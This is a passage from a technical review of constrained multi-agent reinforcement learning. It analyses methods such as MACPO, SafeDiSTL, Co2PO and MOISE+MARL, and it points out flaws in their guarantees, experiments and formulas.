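| Both slow | 4 | 0 |
| One fast, one slow | 0 | 0 |

As before, $\gamma=0.9$ and the limit is 2. A single controller would run both machines fast 20% of the time and earn 52. If each machine makes its own random choice, one will sometimes run fast while the other runs slow, which jams the line. Running each one fast 44.7% of the time just meets the limit, because both are then fast about 20% of the time ($0.447^2\approx0.2$), but it earns only about 32. With separate stationary policies, the machines do best by staying slow, which earns 40.

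The Lagrangian dual is still 52, so the duality gap is now 12. The proof by Paternain and colleagues that CMDPs have no gap relies on mixing policies, and a mixture of "both fast" and "both slow" requires the machines to coordinate. A coin toss that both could see would bring the reward back to 52. With a shared clock, they could both run fast for two steps and slow from then on, for a reward of 51.4.

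### Updating the agents in turn

Another problem arises when all the agents learn at once, because each one chooses its best change assuming the others will stay as they are. Suppose machine A is fast and machine B is slow, so the line is jammed. Either A could slow down or B could speed up to fix this, but if they both change, the line is still jammed.

Gu and colleagues avoid this in multi-agent constrained policy optimisation (MACPO) by updating the agents one after another, in a new random order each round. The first agent improves its policy assuming the others keep theirs. Each later agent takes into account the new policies of the agents updated before it.

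The method depends on an identity that splits the advantage of a joint action into one part for each agent. For two agents,

$$A(s,a^1,a^2)=A^1(s,a^1)+A^2(s,a^1,a^2)$$

The first part is the gain from agent 1's action while agent 2 still follows its old policy. The second part is the further gain from agent 2's action, given agent 1's action. On the jammed line, A gains 4 by slowing down. If B then sped up, its part would be $-4$, so B stays slow.

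The identity is exact and works for any number of agents. If no agent's part is negative on average, the team's total isn't either.

Each agent's update resembles a step of CPO. With one cost per agent, agent $i$ solves

$$\max_{\pi^i}\ \mathbb{E}\big[A^i(s,\mathbf{a}^{\text{earlier}},a^i)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad J_C^i(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C^i(s,a^i)\big]\le d^i,\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi^i\|\pi_k^i)\le\delta$$

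The states come from the team's old policy $\pi_k$, and $\mathbf{a}^{\text{earlier}}$ stands for the actions of the agents that have already updated, drawn from their new policies. MACPO also uses CPO's linear and quadratic approximations, line search and recovery step.

The theory covers a stricter version, which limits the largest change in any state and adds an error term to each predicted cost. Gu and colleagues state that if this version starts from a feasible policy, every later policy is feasible and the team's reward never falls.

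As with CPO, the error term would make the steps tiny. It multiplies the sum of all the agents' policy changes, measured by KL divergence, by $4\gamma\max|A_C^i|/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a largest cost advantage of 0.1, the multiplier is about 3,960. The main experiments allowed each agent an average KL divergence of 0.0065. Each agent's change of that size would add about 26 to the predicted cost, while the limits in most of those experiments were between 0.2 and 5.

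### A flaw in the guarantee

MACPO accounts for teammates' new policies when calculating reward but not when calculating cost. It predicts an agent's cost from that agent's own action, averaging over teammates' actions under their old policies. The proof assumes this is enough, although teammates can change the next state.

Two machines in the same room give a counterexample. Suppose that whenever machine B runs fast, the room is hot for the next step. Machine A incurs a cost of 1 for each step in a hot room, whatever A does, and the limit on its discounted cost is 2. B runs fast 10% of the time, so A's discounted cost is 0.9.

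A's own actions never affect its cost, so its cost advantages are all zero. This makes the predicted change in A's cost zero, along with the error term, which is a multiple of the largest cost advantage. According to the bound, A's cost cannot rise above 0.9, but it would be 9 if B ran fast all the time. B earns more by running fast, so successive updates would eventually push A's cost over its limit.

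This is the same kind of delayed harm as in the red-light example. Giving B a copy of A's cost would make B allow for its own effect. However, if several machines heated the room, each might use up the entire remaining allowance in the same round. Treating costs like reward, so that each agent's prediction includes the updates already made, would solve this too. Zheng and colleagues' IsCPO method does something similar for shared costs by passing information from each agent to those that update after it.

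### MAPPO-Lagrangian and the experiments

Gu and colleagues also propose MAPPO-Lagrangian, a simpler method based on MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams. It updates the agents in turn but replaces MACPO's constrained problem with a Lagrange multiplier for each cost, so it doesn't need the matrix $H$. The published pseudocode resets the multipliers to zero at the start of each agent's turn, then updates them over a few gradient steps (five in the experiments). Gu and colleagues acknowledge that five steps may be too few to enforce the limit early in training.

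They tested both methods on simulated robots whose joints they divided among several agents. In the ant tasks, the robot incurred a cost of 1 for each step in which it fell over or came within 1.8 metres of a wall. The half-cheetah had to avoid moving bombs. The cost limits were 0.2 for the ant and 5 for the half-cheetah, in episodes of 1,000 steps. Another set of tasks used robot arms, including two that had to fit a peg into a hole.

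Over five training runs, both methods quickly brought costs to zero or close to it, while three methods without constraints broke the limits by wide margins. MAPPO-Lagrangian usually earned more reward than MACPO, and on the ant it also beat ordinary MAPPO. Neither constrained method earned more than HAPPO, the best unconstrained method, on any task. The agents started from unsafe policies, so the experiments show the methods can recover from breaches but don't test the guarantee of staying feasible.

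MACPO has done worse in later comparisons. Patel and Truong (2026), in *Co2PO*, ran MACPO and the simpler MAPPO-Lagrangian on four locomotion tasks with a cost limit of 25. MACPO's best return within the limit averaged 738, compared with 1,593 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost never rose above 4 at any checkpoint, far below the limit, while MACPO's reached 27 on the task with the most agents, a six-agent half-cheetah.

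These "teams" are also unusual, because the members are parts of one body. They have the same interests and fall over together.

### Who is to blame for a shared cost?

A shared cost measures how badly the team did, but not which agents should change their behaviour. Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with three warehouse robots carrying a large payload towards an obstacle. To get round it, one robot needs to push sideways while the other two keep pushing forwards. If the payload hits the obstacle and all three robots receive the same penalty, the two that were pushing correctly learn to push less. The team ends up deadlocked, with the payload clear of the obstacle but not moving.

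Credit assignment means working out each agent's contribution to a shared result. Researchers have long studied it for rewards, and SafeDiSTL applies it to costs.

To measure violations, Zheng and colleagues first write the constraint in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time, such as "the payload always stays clear of the obstacles". Each run then has a robustness score, which for a rule of this kind is the smallest safety margin during the run. If the smallest margin is 3 centimetres, the score is 3 and the cost of the run is 0. If the payload gets 5 centimetres too close at the worst moment, the score is $-5$ and the cost is 5.

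This cost depends only on the worst moment, but training needs a cost for each step. SafeDiSTL therefore charges the team whenever the violation becomes worse than it has been so far. If $v_t$ is the violation after step $t$, the charge is

$$\Delta c_t=\max\big(0,\ v_t-\max(0,v_0,\dots,v_{t-1})\big)$$

and the charges add up to the worst violation in the run.

The next step is to find out how much each robot could have changed the result. A simulator with differentiable dynamics makes it possible to calculate how a small change in a robot's push would have moved the payload, and how that would have changed the safety margin later in the run. For robot $i$ at step $t$, the sensitivity is

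$$z_{i,t}=\Big\|\frac{\partial(-\tilde\rho)}{\partial a_{i,t}}\Big\|$$

where $\tilde\rho$ is a smoothed version of the robustness score. Smoothing is useful because the exact score depends on a single moment, so its derivative would carry no information about other near misses.

SafeDiSTL then divides each charge in proportion to the sensitivities at that step:

$$\tilde c_{i,t}=N\,\Delta c_t\,\frac{z_{i,t}}{\sum_j z_{j,t}}$$

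Here $N$ is the number of robots. Multiplying by $N$ keeps the average charge per robot equal to the team's charge.

Suppose the payload gets too close by 2 cm at step 2, 5 cm at step 3 and 3 cm at step 4. The sensitivities of the three robots are in the ratio 1:1:2 at step 2 and 6:3:1 at step 3.

| Step | Violation | Team's charge | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
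| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 5 | 6.9 | 4.2 | 3.9 |

At step 3, for example, robot 1 has 0.6 of the total sensitivity, so its charge is $3\times3\times0.6=5.4$. The three totals average 5, which is the team's cost. An equal division would charge each robot 5. Step 4 adds nothing, even though the payload is still too close, because the violation is no longer at its worst.

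Each robot learns from the shared reward minus its share of the team's cost, with that share weighted by a Lagrange multiplier. The method uses cost advantages to attribute each robot's share to its earlier decisions. The multiplier changes with the team's total cost, so how the cost is divided affects what each robot learns but not how strict the limit is.

### How well the division works

Zheng and colleagues compared SafeDiSTL with MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and ordinary MAPPO, which ignores the constraint. In the transport task, three agents pushed a package past one, two or three obstacles. In the navigation task, the four agents that had to stay connected moved through two barriers. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal without breaking the constraint, averaged over six training runs.

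| Task | SafeDiSTL | MAPPO-Lagrangian | MACPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, one obstacle | 35.6 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 8.8 |
| Transport, two obstacles | 16.2 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Transport, three obstacles | 3.5 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Navigation | 43.9 | 32.8 | 4.4 | 0.8 |

In transport, SafeDiSTL achieved 1.6 to 5.1 times as many safe successes as MAPPO-Lagrangian. With one obstacle, MAPPO was the stronger baseline, and SafeDiSTL achieved about 4 times as many safe successes as MAPPO. The "11.1%" improvement that Zheng and colleagues report for navigation is in percentage points.

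These are large gains from a low base. Even the best transport team failed in nearly two thirds of its runs. In navigation, SafeDiSTL kept the network connected slightly less often than MAPPO-Lagrangian (54.7% against 56.6%) but did better overall because it reached the goal more often.

In the third task, traffic control, six agents decided how many vehicles to let into a shared central area with a limit of about 8,786. MAPPO, which did not enforce the limit, overfilled the area. SafeDiSTL completed 71.4% as many trips as MAPPO, compared with 47.6% for MACPO and 42.5% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. These three constrained methods all kept the area below its limit nearly all the time.

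SafeDiSTL differs from the baselines in more than how it divides the cost among agents. Its agents share one policy network, while each agent in MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian has its own. The baselines also assign a cost at every step, but SafeDiSTL does so only when a step is worse than all earlier ones. A better test of the division would keep SafeDiSTL's other features and divide the cost equally.

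In transport with one obstacle, dividing blame equally kept the package clear of the obstacle in about 75% of runs but got it to the goal in at most 8.4%, which is the predicted deadlock. SafeDiSTL kept it clear in 82.0% and reached the goal in 42.2%. In navigation, the best version with equal division had a safe success rate of 12.0%, so how blame was divided mattered there too.

In traffic control it didn't help. With equal division, the agents completed 78.6% as many trips as with MAPPO, more than with SafeDiSTL, and exceeded the limit for only slightly longer. SafeDiSTL's improvement over MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian must therefore come from something else, possibly the way it measures cost. The six agents have much the same job, so there may be little to gain from distinguishing between them.

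SafeDiSTL depends heavily on the simulator. Derivatives are hard to obtain when objects collide or slide against each other, which is common in transport. Zheng and colleagues suggest estimating them by changing each action slightly and running the simulation again, but this takes more computation. They haven't tested the method on real robots.

Another limitation is that the sensitivity measures how much a robot could have changed the outcome, but not whether it made the outcome better or worse. The robot that does most to prevent a collision may therefore be assigned the largest share of the cost. Zheng and colleagues leave this problem for future work. They also note that preserving the total cost doesn't guarantee that the agents' updates follow the gradient of the team's cost.

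### Constraints between pairs

Many shared costs involve only two agents at a time. The total number of collisions, for example, is a sum over pairs. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) uses this structure to avoid evaluating every joint action. Ten agents form 45 pairs. If each agent has five actions, each pair has 25 combinations, so the method considers 1,125 values per step instead of nearly ten million.

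One neural network estimates reward and cost separately for every pair of agents, and the method combines the two estimates with a Lagrange multiplier. The agents then use a procedure called Max-Sum to agree on their actions. Each agent receives messages about how much value its pairs could achieve for each action it might take, and it passes on this information. After several rounds, it chooses the action with the highest total. Because the reward and cost estimates remain separate, the designer can make the team more or less cautious by changing the multiplier, without retraining.

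Amaya-Corredor and colleagues tested teams of three to ten agents that had to spread out over landmarks without colliding. They report equal or better coverage than five other methods, including MAPPO-Lagrangian, at any given collision rate. With ten agents, MAPPO was comparable at some settings, though less consistent. The size of the advantage is unclear because the text gives 70–82% coverage for three agents, but the scale of the corresponding graph stops at about 50%.

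The theory has two weak points. First, the cost estimate assumes that after the current step the agents will pursue reward and ignore cost, but they don't. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence guarantees don't strictly cover the policy the agents follow. Second, they rely on the zero-gap theorem for agents with separate policies. The two machines on the production line meet their assumptions, yet the gap there was 12.

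The method suits agents that can get in each other's way but don't otherwise interact. Its theory requires each agent's next state to depend only on its own state and action. Three robots carrying one payload break this condition because each moves the others. Some costs also can't be written as a sum over pairs of agents, such as one that arises only if three machines run fast at once. The graph can include groups of three or more, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the largest group.

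### Warnings between agents

Patel and Truong argue that many safety failures in teams are coordination failures, in which agents misjudge each other's timing or intentions. Their method, Co2PO, lets agents warn one another. Each agent predicts the probability that it will incur a significant cost within the next eight steps. If the probability is high enough, it posts a message to a shared blackboard, giving a summary of its state, its intentions and whether it will yield. The other agents read up to three of the most relevant messages before they act. Training otherwise follows the usual Lagrangian approach.

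The table shows the best return within the limit of 25 for each locomotion task, with the highest average cost at any checkpoint in brackets.

| Robot | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | Co2PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, two agents | 663 (0) | 1,904 (3) | 2,054 (133) |
| Half-cheetah, six agents | 1,236 (27) | 1,778 (4) | 1,894 (154) |
| Ant, two agents | 493 (1) | 1,315 (3) | 1,418 (133) |
| Ant, four agents | 559 (2) | 1,374 (4) | 1,468 (126) |

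Co2PO earned about 7% more reward than MAPPO-Lagrangian, but its cost during training peaked at five to six times the limit. A summary table in the paper gives a higher average peak of 231, which doesn't match the figures for the individual tasks. The final policies had average costs between 9 and 15, within the limit. Co2PO needed between 1.6 and 2.8 million of its 3 million training steps to find a policy that complied, whereas MAPPO-Lagrangian complied at its first checkpoint.

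The messages seem to be responsible for the extra return. Without the blackboard, Co2PO's return was 1,907 on the two-agent half-cheetah and 1,365 on the four-agent ant, almost the same as MAPPO-Lagrangian's. When agents posted at every step, the return on the ant fell to 1,284, no better than with no blackboard, so it matters that agents post only when they expect trouble.

Co2PO needs a detailed cost at every step to train its predictions, and its agents must all be able to access the same blackboard. It didn't solve the three harder navigation tasks. In two of them, no method met the cost limit in the time available. In the third, every method had zero cost, and unconstrained HAPPO earned the highest reward.

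### Limits without a central controller

All of these methods use some central information during training. In a large network, there may be no one who has this information, or the agents may not want to share it. *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers devices on a wireless network that try to maximise the total data they send while each stays within its own transmission budget.

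Each agent has its own constraint and Lagrange multiplier. Earlier methods of this kind gave every agent access to all the multipliers, which Dai and colleagues regard as a privacy risk. In their method, agents exchange multipliers and policy parameters only with their neighbours. Each agent keeps running estimates of the others' values, which gradually become accurate as information spreads between neighbours.

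The method assumes that influence fades with distance, because a change spreads only one neighbour per step and discounting reduces its effect at each step. The approximation error is proportional to $\gamma^{(\kappa+1)/\kappa_p}$, where $\kappa$ is how far away an agent looks for information and $\kappa_p$ is the distance over which its policy depends on others. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\kappa_p=1$, reducing this factor to 0.01 requires $\kappa=43$, which would cover the whole of many networks.

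Dai and colleagues prove that the algorithm gets close to a stationary point, where small changes to the policies or multipliers bring no improvement. This is a weaker guarantee than finding the best feasible policy. The multipliers are capped, and the definition allows a stationary point to break an agent's limit if that agent's multiplier has reached the cap. Dai and colleagues report that their algorithm did better than existing ones in simulations of a wireless network.

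### What separates a team from an organisation

The payload and connected-robot examples are good evidence that a cost can express a requirement that no agent can meet alone. To that extent, critics who say that CMDPs apply only to single agents are wrong. But in all of these methods, each limit applies either to a particular agent or to the whole team. If one robot takes over another's job, the first robot's limits don't change unless the designer has recorded the jobs in the state. The methods have no separate way to represent a role, or an obligation that one agent owes to another.

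An agent also cannot change a teammate's limits. Co2PO's signal to yield comes closest to an instruction, but the other agents only learn whether responding to it is beneficial. An agent that ignores the signal hasn't broken any rule, and the signal means the same thing whoever sends it.

SafeDiSTL also assigns blame differently from an organisation. Suppose one of the three warehouse robots must watch for obstacles and warn the others. It fails to do so, and the other two push the payload into a shelf. SafeDiSTL calculates each robot's influence while holding the other robots' recorded actions fixed, so it ignores how a warning would have changed those actions. The two that pushed would share all the blame, whereas a manager would probably address the lookout's failure first.

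## Fifth view: describe the organisation first, then train under it

In the warehouse example, the lookout had a job, but the training method didn't represent it. Soulé and colleagues want the designer to first describe the organisation's roles and goals in a formal language, and then have the agents train to fit that description.

Soulé and colleagues want constraints to specify agents' roles and intermediate goals as well as keep them safe. CPO, Lagrangian methods and shields have no ready-made way to do this, for example to assign one agent to cook and another to serve. Soulé and colleagues add that much multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) research concentrates on individual agents, which gives users little control over the team as a whole.

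Teams of agents often divide the work without instructions. Soulé and colleagues say an agent has an implicit role if it behaves in much the same way in every run and its behaviour complements that of its teammates. But the designer did not choose that role and may not be able to tell what it is. Soulé and colleagues expect agents with stated roles to learn faster, because those agents have fewer policies to search through.

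### The MOISE+ model

MOISE+ predates deep reinforcement learning. Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2002) presented it in *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations* to combine models of how a group of agents is structured, such as who has authority over whom, with models of the group's plans. A team that has only plans has no guidance when none of them fits the situation, and a team that has only a structure must work out a new plan every time. MOISE+ describes structure and plans separately, then connects them through permissions and obligations. The paper uses a football team as its example.

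The structural part starts with roles, which can inherit from one another. For example, an attacker is a kind of player, so any rule about players also covers attackers. Roles are connected by three kinds of link. An acquaintance link lets an agent keep information about another agent, a communication link lets it send messages to that agent, and an authority link lets it control that agent. Authority includes communication, which includes acquaintance.

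Agents play their roles in groups. For each role in a group, the designer sets the smallest and largest number of agents. An agent may hold two roles only if the designer has declared them compatible. The football team must have one defence group, one attack group, one leader and one or two coaches. The leader can also play as a back or in midfield.

The functional part is a tree of goals. To score, the team must get the ball to midfield, then into the attack, then towards the opponents' goal. A plan can arrange smaller goals in sequence, as alternatives or in parallel. It can also have an estimated success rate, which is 80% for the scoring plan. A mission is a set of goals that an agent commits to together, and the designer states how many agents each mission needs.

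The deontic part, which covers duties, has two kinds of statement:

$$\text{per}(\rho,m,tc)\qquad\text{obl}(\rho,m,tc)$$

The first gives agents in role $\rho$ permission to take on mission $m$ during the periods $tc$, and the second requires them to. In the football team, the goalkeeper has permission to take on the mission at the top of the scoring plan, and so may decide to start the plan. That decision obliges the backs, midfielders and attackers to take up their own missions.

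Hübner and colleagues left open whether agents would obey. *Moise specifications* (Hübner, 2013), a draft of the rules behind the later software, describes two responses to a breach. By default, the software makes the offending action fail, so an agent cannot take a role that has no vacancies. Alternatively, the breach can create an obligation for some agent to deal with it. The later version also gives obligations deadlines.

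The five kinds of rule from the hospital ward all have a natural place in the model.

| Rule on the ward | How a designer could write it in MOISE+ |
|---|---|
| Only a doctor may prescribe | Give only the doctor role permission for the prescribing mission |
| At least two nurses are present | Set a minimum of two agents for the nurse role |
| Nobody checks a dose they drew up | Make "preparer" and "checker" incompatible roles |
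| A doctor sees each new patient within four hours | Add an obligation with a deadline |
| Nurses follow the nurse in charge | Add an authority link between the two roles |

Compatibility between roles applies within a group, so the designer can treat each dose as its own small group and make preparer and checker incompatible there. If the two roles were incompatible across the whole ward, a nurse who prepared one dose could never check anyone else's.

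The authority link records that the nurse in charge may control the others, but it doesn't specify how an order changes what they have to do. Hübner's software checks ten properties, including head counts and incompatible roles, and none of them concerns links.

Organising agents in this way can also slow them down. Jensen (2010), in *An Investigation of the Advantages of Organization-Centered Multi-Agent Systems*, programmed two teams for a version of the video game Bomberman, one with MOISE+ and one without. Writing the organisation first made him think harder about what the team was for, and the code was clear but wordy. The MOISE+ explorer had to report each finished goal and wait for the next, while the ordinary explorer moved on at once. Jensen bases this comparison on his experience of building both teams, not on measured scores.

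### Turning roles into training signals

Jensen's agents followed plans that he wrote by hand. Soulé and colleagues' framework, MOISE+MARL, applies the same organisational model to agents that learn. The designer connects the model to the agents with three functions called constraint guides.

The role action guide takes the agent's history of observations and actions, along with its latest observation, and returns the actions expected of an agent in that role. It also returns a constraint hardness $ch$ between 0 and 1 (1 by default), which sets how strictly the agent must keep to those actions. The role reward guide subtracts a penalty if the agent takes any other action. The goal reward guide adds a bonus if the agent's history contains a sequence of events that marks a goal as reached.

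Nobody could list every possible history, so the designer describes them with patterns. A pattern might match any history in which a nurse draws up a dose, waits at most two steps and then calls a colleague. The designer can also write ordinary code that inspects the history.

Other functions, called linkers, assign each agent to a role and attach the guides to roles and goals. MOISE+ already defines which goals make up a mission and which roles may or must take it on. The formal definition assigns each role to exactly one agent. Taken literally, this would prevent a ward from having two nurses in the same role. One of the experiments has several predators hunting together, so the software is presumably less strict.

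### One nurse, one step

Suppose a simulated nurse has just drawn up a dose of morphine and sees that it needs checking. The nurse can sign as the checker, call a colleague, see a patient or wait. The learned policy gives signing a probability of 0.4 and each of the other actions 0.2. Because the nurse's history shows that they drew up the dose, the role action guide returns every action except signing, with a hardness of 0.9.

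According to the paper's prose, the framework now draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.9, the nurse must choose one of the three expected actions, each with probability one third. Otherwise, all four actions are available. The nurse therefore signs with probability $0.1\times0.4=0.04$.

Say the nurse calls a colleague. The environment moves to its next state and returns its usual reward $R$, to which the framework adds

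$$\sum_m v_m(t)\,\frac{G_m}{1-p+\epsilon}\;+\;(1-ch)\,r_{\text{role}}$$

Here $G_m$ is the bonus for the goals of mission $m$, and $v_m(t)$ is 1 during the mission's permitted hours and 0 outside them. The number $p$ is 1 if the mission is obligatory for the nurse and 0 if it is only permitted, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. The role penalty $r_{\text{role}}$ is zero here because calling a colleague was on the list.

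If calling a colleague completes a goal with a bonus of 5, and $\epsilon=0.1$, the nurse receives 50 when the mission is an obligation and about 4.5 when it is only a permission. So in training, an obligation differs from a permission only in the size of its bonus. Nothing in the framework except the lost bonus keeps a nurse from ignoring a duty, so a large enough reward for doing something else could make neglect worthwhile. The gap between the two bonuses also depends heavily on $\epsilon$, which the definition only requires to be positive.

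The formula and the prose appear to apply hardness in opposite directions. In the formula, the agent may choose from all its actions when the random number is below the hardness, and otherwise must keep to the list. The formula also multiplies the role penalty by $1-ch$, whereas the prose weights it by the hardness. With a penalty of 10 for signing, the two versions give the nurse these incentives.

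| Hardness | Chance of signing (prose) | Chance of signing (formula) | Penalty for signing (prose) | Penalty for signing (formula) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 10 | 0 |

Under the formula, a role with the maximum hardness has no effect. Soulé and colleagues published the same mismatched formula and explanation in both the preprint and the conference proceedings.

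The experimental results match the prose description. With a hardness of 1, agents in a cooking game never broke their roles. With a hardness of 0, they did so 7.1% of the time, the same rate as agents with no organisation. This also suggests that the penalty had no effect at a hardness of 0, although the formula would apply it in full. Soulé and colleagues may instead have used the figure for agents with no organisation as their zero-hardness case.

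### Four simulated teams

Soulé and colleagues tested the framework in four environments. In Predator-Prey, several predators had to catch prey together. In Overcooked-AI, a cooking game, agents worked as chef, assistant or server. In a warehouse environment that the researchers designed themselves, transporters and inventory managers delivered goods. In a simulated computer network, defenders had to detect and counter attacks.

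The researchers first trained agents without an organisation, using four algorithms. MAPPO is the team version of PPO, MADDPG trains each agent's policy with information from the whole team, Q-Mix combines the agents' separate action-values into one for the team, and COMA estimates how much each agent contributed to the shared reward. For each environment, the researchers took the algorithm with the highest reward and used it again to train agents with roles and missions at a hardness of 1. They ran each combination of algorithm and environment five times.

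The table shows each result without the organisation, then with it. Organisational fit is the researchers' measure of how closely a team's behaviour resembles an organisation.

| Environment | Algorithm | Reward | Role violations | Organisational fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey | MADDPG | 200.1 → 245.8 | 12.3% → 0% | 0.43 → 0.87 |
| Overcooked-AI | MAPPO | 348.2 → 391.2 | 7.1% → 0% | 0.48 → 0.91 |
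| Warehouse | Q-Mix | 257.4 → 307.1 | 7.8% → 0% | 0.50 → 0.90 |
| Cyber-defence | COMA | 162.4 → 188.9 | 12.2% → 0% | 0.45 → 0.83 |

Rewards rose by 12% to 23%, so the roles did not make the teams less effective. Rewards also varied less, and the teams had higher robustness scores, which were measured in a set of more challenging scenarios. In Overcooked-AI, for example, the score rose from 0.71 to 0.89.

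At a hardness of 1, the agent cannot choose a forbidden action, so the absence of violations mainly confirms that the software works. Even without roles, agents had violation rates of only 7% to 12%, which suggests that the rules mostly matched what the agents would have learned to do anyway. A harder test would use a role that conflicts with the reward, as a rule against checking one's own work often does.

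Soulé and colleagues acknowledge another possible bias, which is that they designed the organisations to cover every observation the agents could make. On a real ward, a situation would eventually arise that the rule-writers had not thought of, and the guide would have no suitable list of actions to return.

Most of the increase in reward seems to come from the goal bonuses, which are a form of reward shaping. AGR+MARL, a version of the framework with roles but no explicit goals, earned 348.9 in Overcooked-AI, almost the same as with no organisation. Adding goals raised the reward to 391.2. Roles alone account for about 18% of the gain in Predator-Prey and 43% in the warehouse. Soulé and colleagues don't say whether the reported rewards include the bonuses. If they do, the bonuses themselves make up part of the increase.

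The researchers conclude that value-based methods such as Q-Mix give less stable results than methods that train a policy directly. The experiments can't show this, because the researchers ran each algorithm in only one environment. With an organisation, Q-Mix's reward had a standard deviation of 13.8, lower than MADDPG's 15.2.

### Measuring organisational fit

Soulé and colleagues measure fit with Trajectory-based Evaluation in MOISE+MARL (TEMM), which tries to infer an organisation from recorded behaviour. It first identifies roles by clustering agents whose histories share a long common sequence of observations and actions, and it treats that sequence as their role. If one role's sequence is contained in another's, the role with the shorter sequence inherits from the other. The structural part of the score depends on how far each agent's history departs from the role TEMM found for it.

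To find goals, TEMM next maps how the team moves from one combined observation to the next in successful runs, groups similar observations and picks out points that the runs tend to pass through. These points become the implicit goals, which TEMM groups into missions. If agents in a role pursue only one mission's goals during a certain period, TEMM infers an obligation; if they may also pursue other goals, it infers a permission. The distance between the inferred goals and the agents' actual observations gives the functional part of the score, and the total fit combines both parts.

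TEMM compares the agents with roles that it found in their own behaviour, so this measure is in a narrow sense independent of the designer's specification, but what it measures is regularity. A team that consistently followed the wrong roles could score well. Restricting agents to a few actions and rewarding particular sequences should make almost any team more regular, so a rise in fit from 0.43 to 0.87 doesn't establish that the agents learned the roles the designer intended.

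The consistency score tests this more directly, because it compares the roles and missions that TEMM inferred with the ones the designer specified. It was 0.81 in Predator-Prey, 0.89 in Overcooked-AI, 0.88 in the warehouse and 0.76 in cyber-defence. These scores are fairly high, but there is no comparison score for untrained agents or for agents under a different specification.

The method also depends on human judgement. Soulé and colleagues chose TEMM's clustering settings by hand and recommend that users inspect the inferred roles and remove any that look spurious. A user who knows the intended roles may tend to keep the inferred roles that match them. The researchers watched the agents where they could, including in Predator-Prey, and found that their behaviour fit the roles. A useful test would be to train a team under arbitrary action restrictions and have someone who didn't know the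 restrictions run TEMM. If the fit were just as high, the score would be weak evidence of the organisation's quality.

### How different is this from constrained learning?

MOISE+MARL enforces roles with the same tools as the methods it criticises. At a hardness of 1, the role action guide masks actions as a safe action set does, but it keeps the actions that suit the role instead of those that are safe. Penalties and bonuses change the reward. The main advance is the interface, which lets the designer name a role once, attach rules to it and assign it to an agent. A hospital manager can read and correct a list of duties more easily than a set of unlabelled cost functions.

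Soulé and colleagues compared the framework only with unconstrained agents and with AGR+MARL. They did not test CPO, its team version MACPO or a Lagrangian method on the same roles, so the experiments don't show whether the framework controls agents better than constrained learning does.

They also give no bound on violations, but the prose version of the mechanism implies a simple one. An agent can leave its role's list only when the random number exceeds the hardness, so the chance of doing so at any step is at most $1-ch$. If each such action costs 1, its expected discounted total is at most

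$$\frac{1-ch}{1-\gamma}$$

With $ch=0.9$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this is 1. Hardness therefore acts much like a cost limit in a CMDP, except that it applies the same cap to every step. Unlike CPO's worst-case bound, this bound holds from the start of training and doesn't depend on any estimate of cost. But a hardness slightly below 1 still permits many breaches in a long run. The nurse who signs improperly with probability 0.04 has less than a 2% chance of getting through 100 such doses without a breach.

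The bound also covers only the actions that a guide excludes. It doesn't apply to missions, because the framework encourages them only with bonuses. An agent could therefore comply perfectly with its role and still never see a patient within four hours.

### The parts left out of training

In MOISE+MARL, links, compatibilities and head counts have no separate effect on training. Soulé and colleagues argue that links and compatibilities are inherent to roles, and that goals and missions cover plans, head counts for missions and preferences between missions.

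The argument works best if each agent keeps the same role. The designer can then check role compatibilities and the number of agents in each role once, before training. In a real organisation, people change roles, go home and hand over unfinished work. A role can then end up with too many or too few agents in the middle of a run, and an agent may move into a role that conflicts with what it did an hour earlier.

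A designer could restore some of this by hand. The worked example did so for separation of duties by having the guide search the nurse's history. For authority, a nurse's guide could return "go to bay 3" whenever the latest observation includes that order from the nurse in charge. But the designer would have to write this rule separately from the authority link, so changing the link would not update the guide.

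Head counts are harder to handle because each guide depends on only one agent's history and observation. Suppose a ward needs two nurses, three are on duty, and each guide lets its nurse leave as long as three are present. If two leave at the same moment, both have followed their guides, but the ward is one nurse short. Taking turns, as in Soulé and colleagues' formula, avoids the problem if the second nurse sees that the first has gone. Agents that act simultaneously would need a rule about their joint action.

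### Using trained agents as a design tool

Training can also help a designer decide what the organisation should be. *A MARL-based Approach for Easing MAS Organization Engineering* (Soulé, Jamont and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure called AOMEA for environments too complicated for a designer to work out the best organisation in advance.

AOMEA has four phases. The designer builds a simulation, trains agents in it under whatever organisational rules are already known, studies the roles and plans that emerge, and then programs new agents by hand based on the best ones. In a leader-follower team, the designer might forbid some agents to send orders and require others to send them. If one leader with several followers caught more prey during training in a hunting game, the designer could adopt that structure. The analysis phase also tries to infer head counts and compatible roles, which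 MOISE+MARL omits from training.

AOMEA's last phase is the most relevant to safety. The method uses learning to suggest an organisation, but relies on ordinary programming to make it dependable. Soulé and colleagues explain that trained agents may behave unexpectedly, while hand-written ones can carry the guarantees that sensitive environments need.

*Assisting Multi-Agent System Design with MOISE+ and MARL* presents a later method, MAMAD, which has four activities: modelling the environment, training under organisational constraints, analysing what emerges and transferring the result to real use. It treats the whole task as constrained optimisation, in which agents maximise reward while respecting MOISE+ roles and goals. This brings it close to the CMDP approach that Soulé and colleagues had set out to go beyond. The abstract reports good performance, compliance and less manual work, but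 gives no figures.

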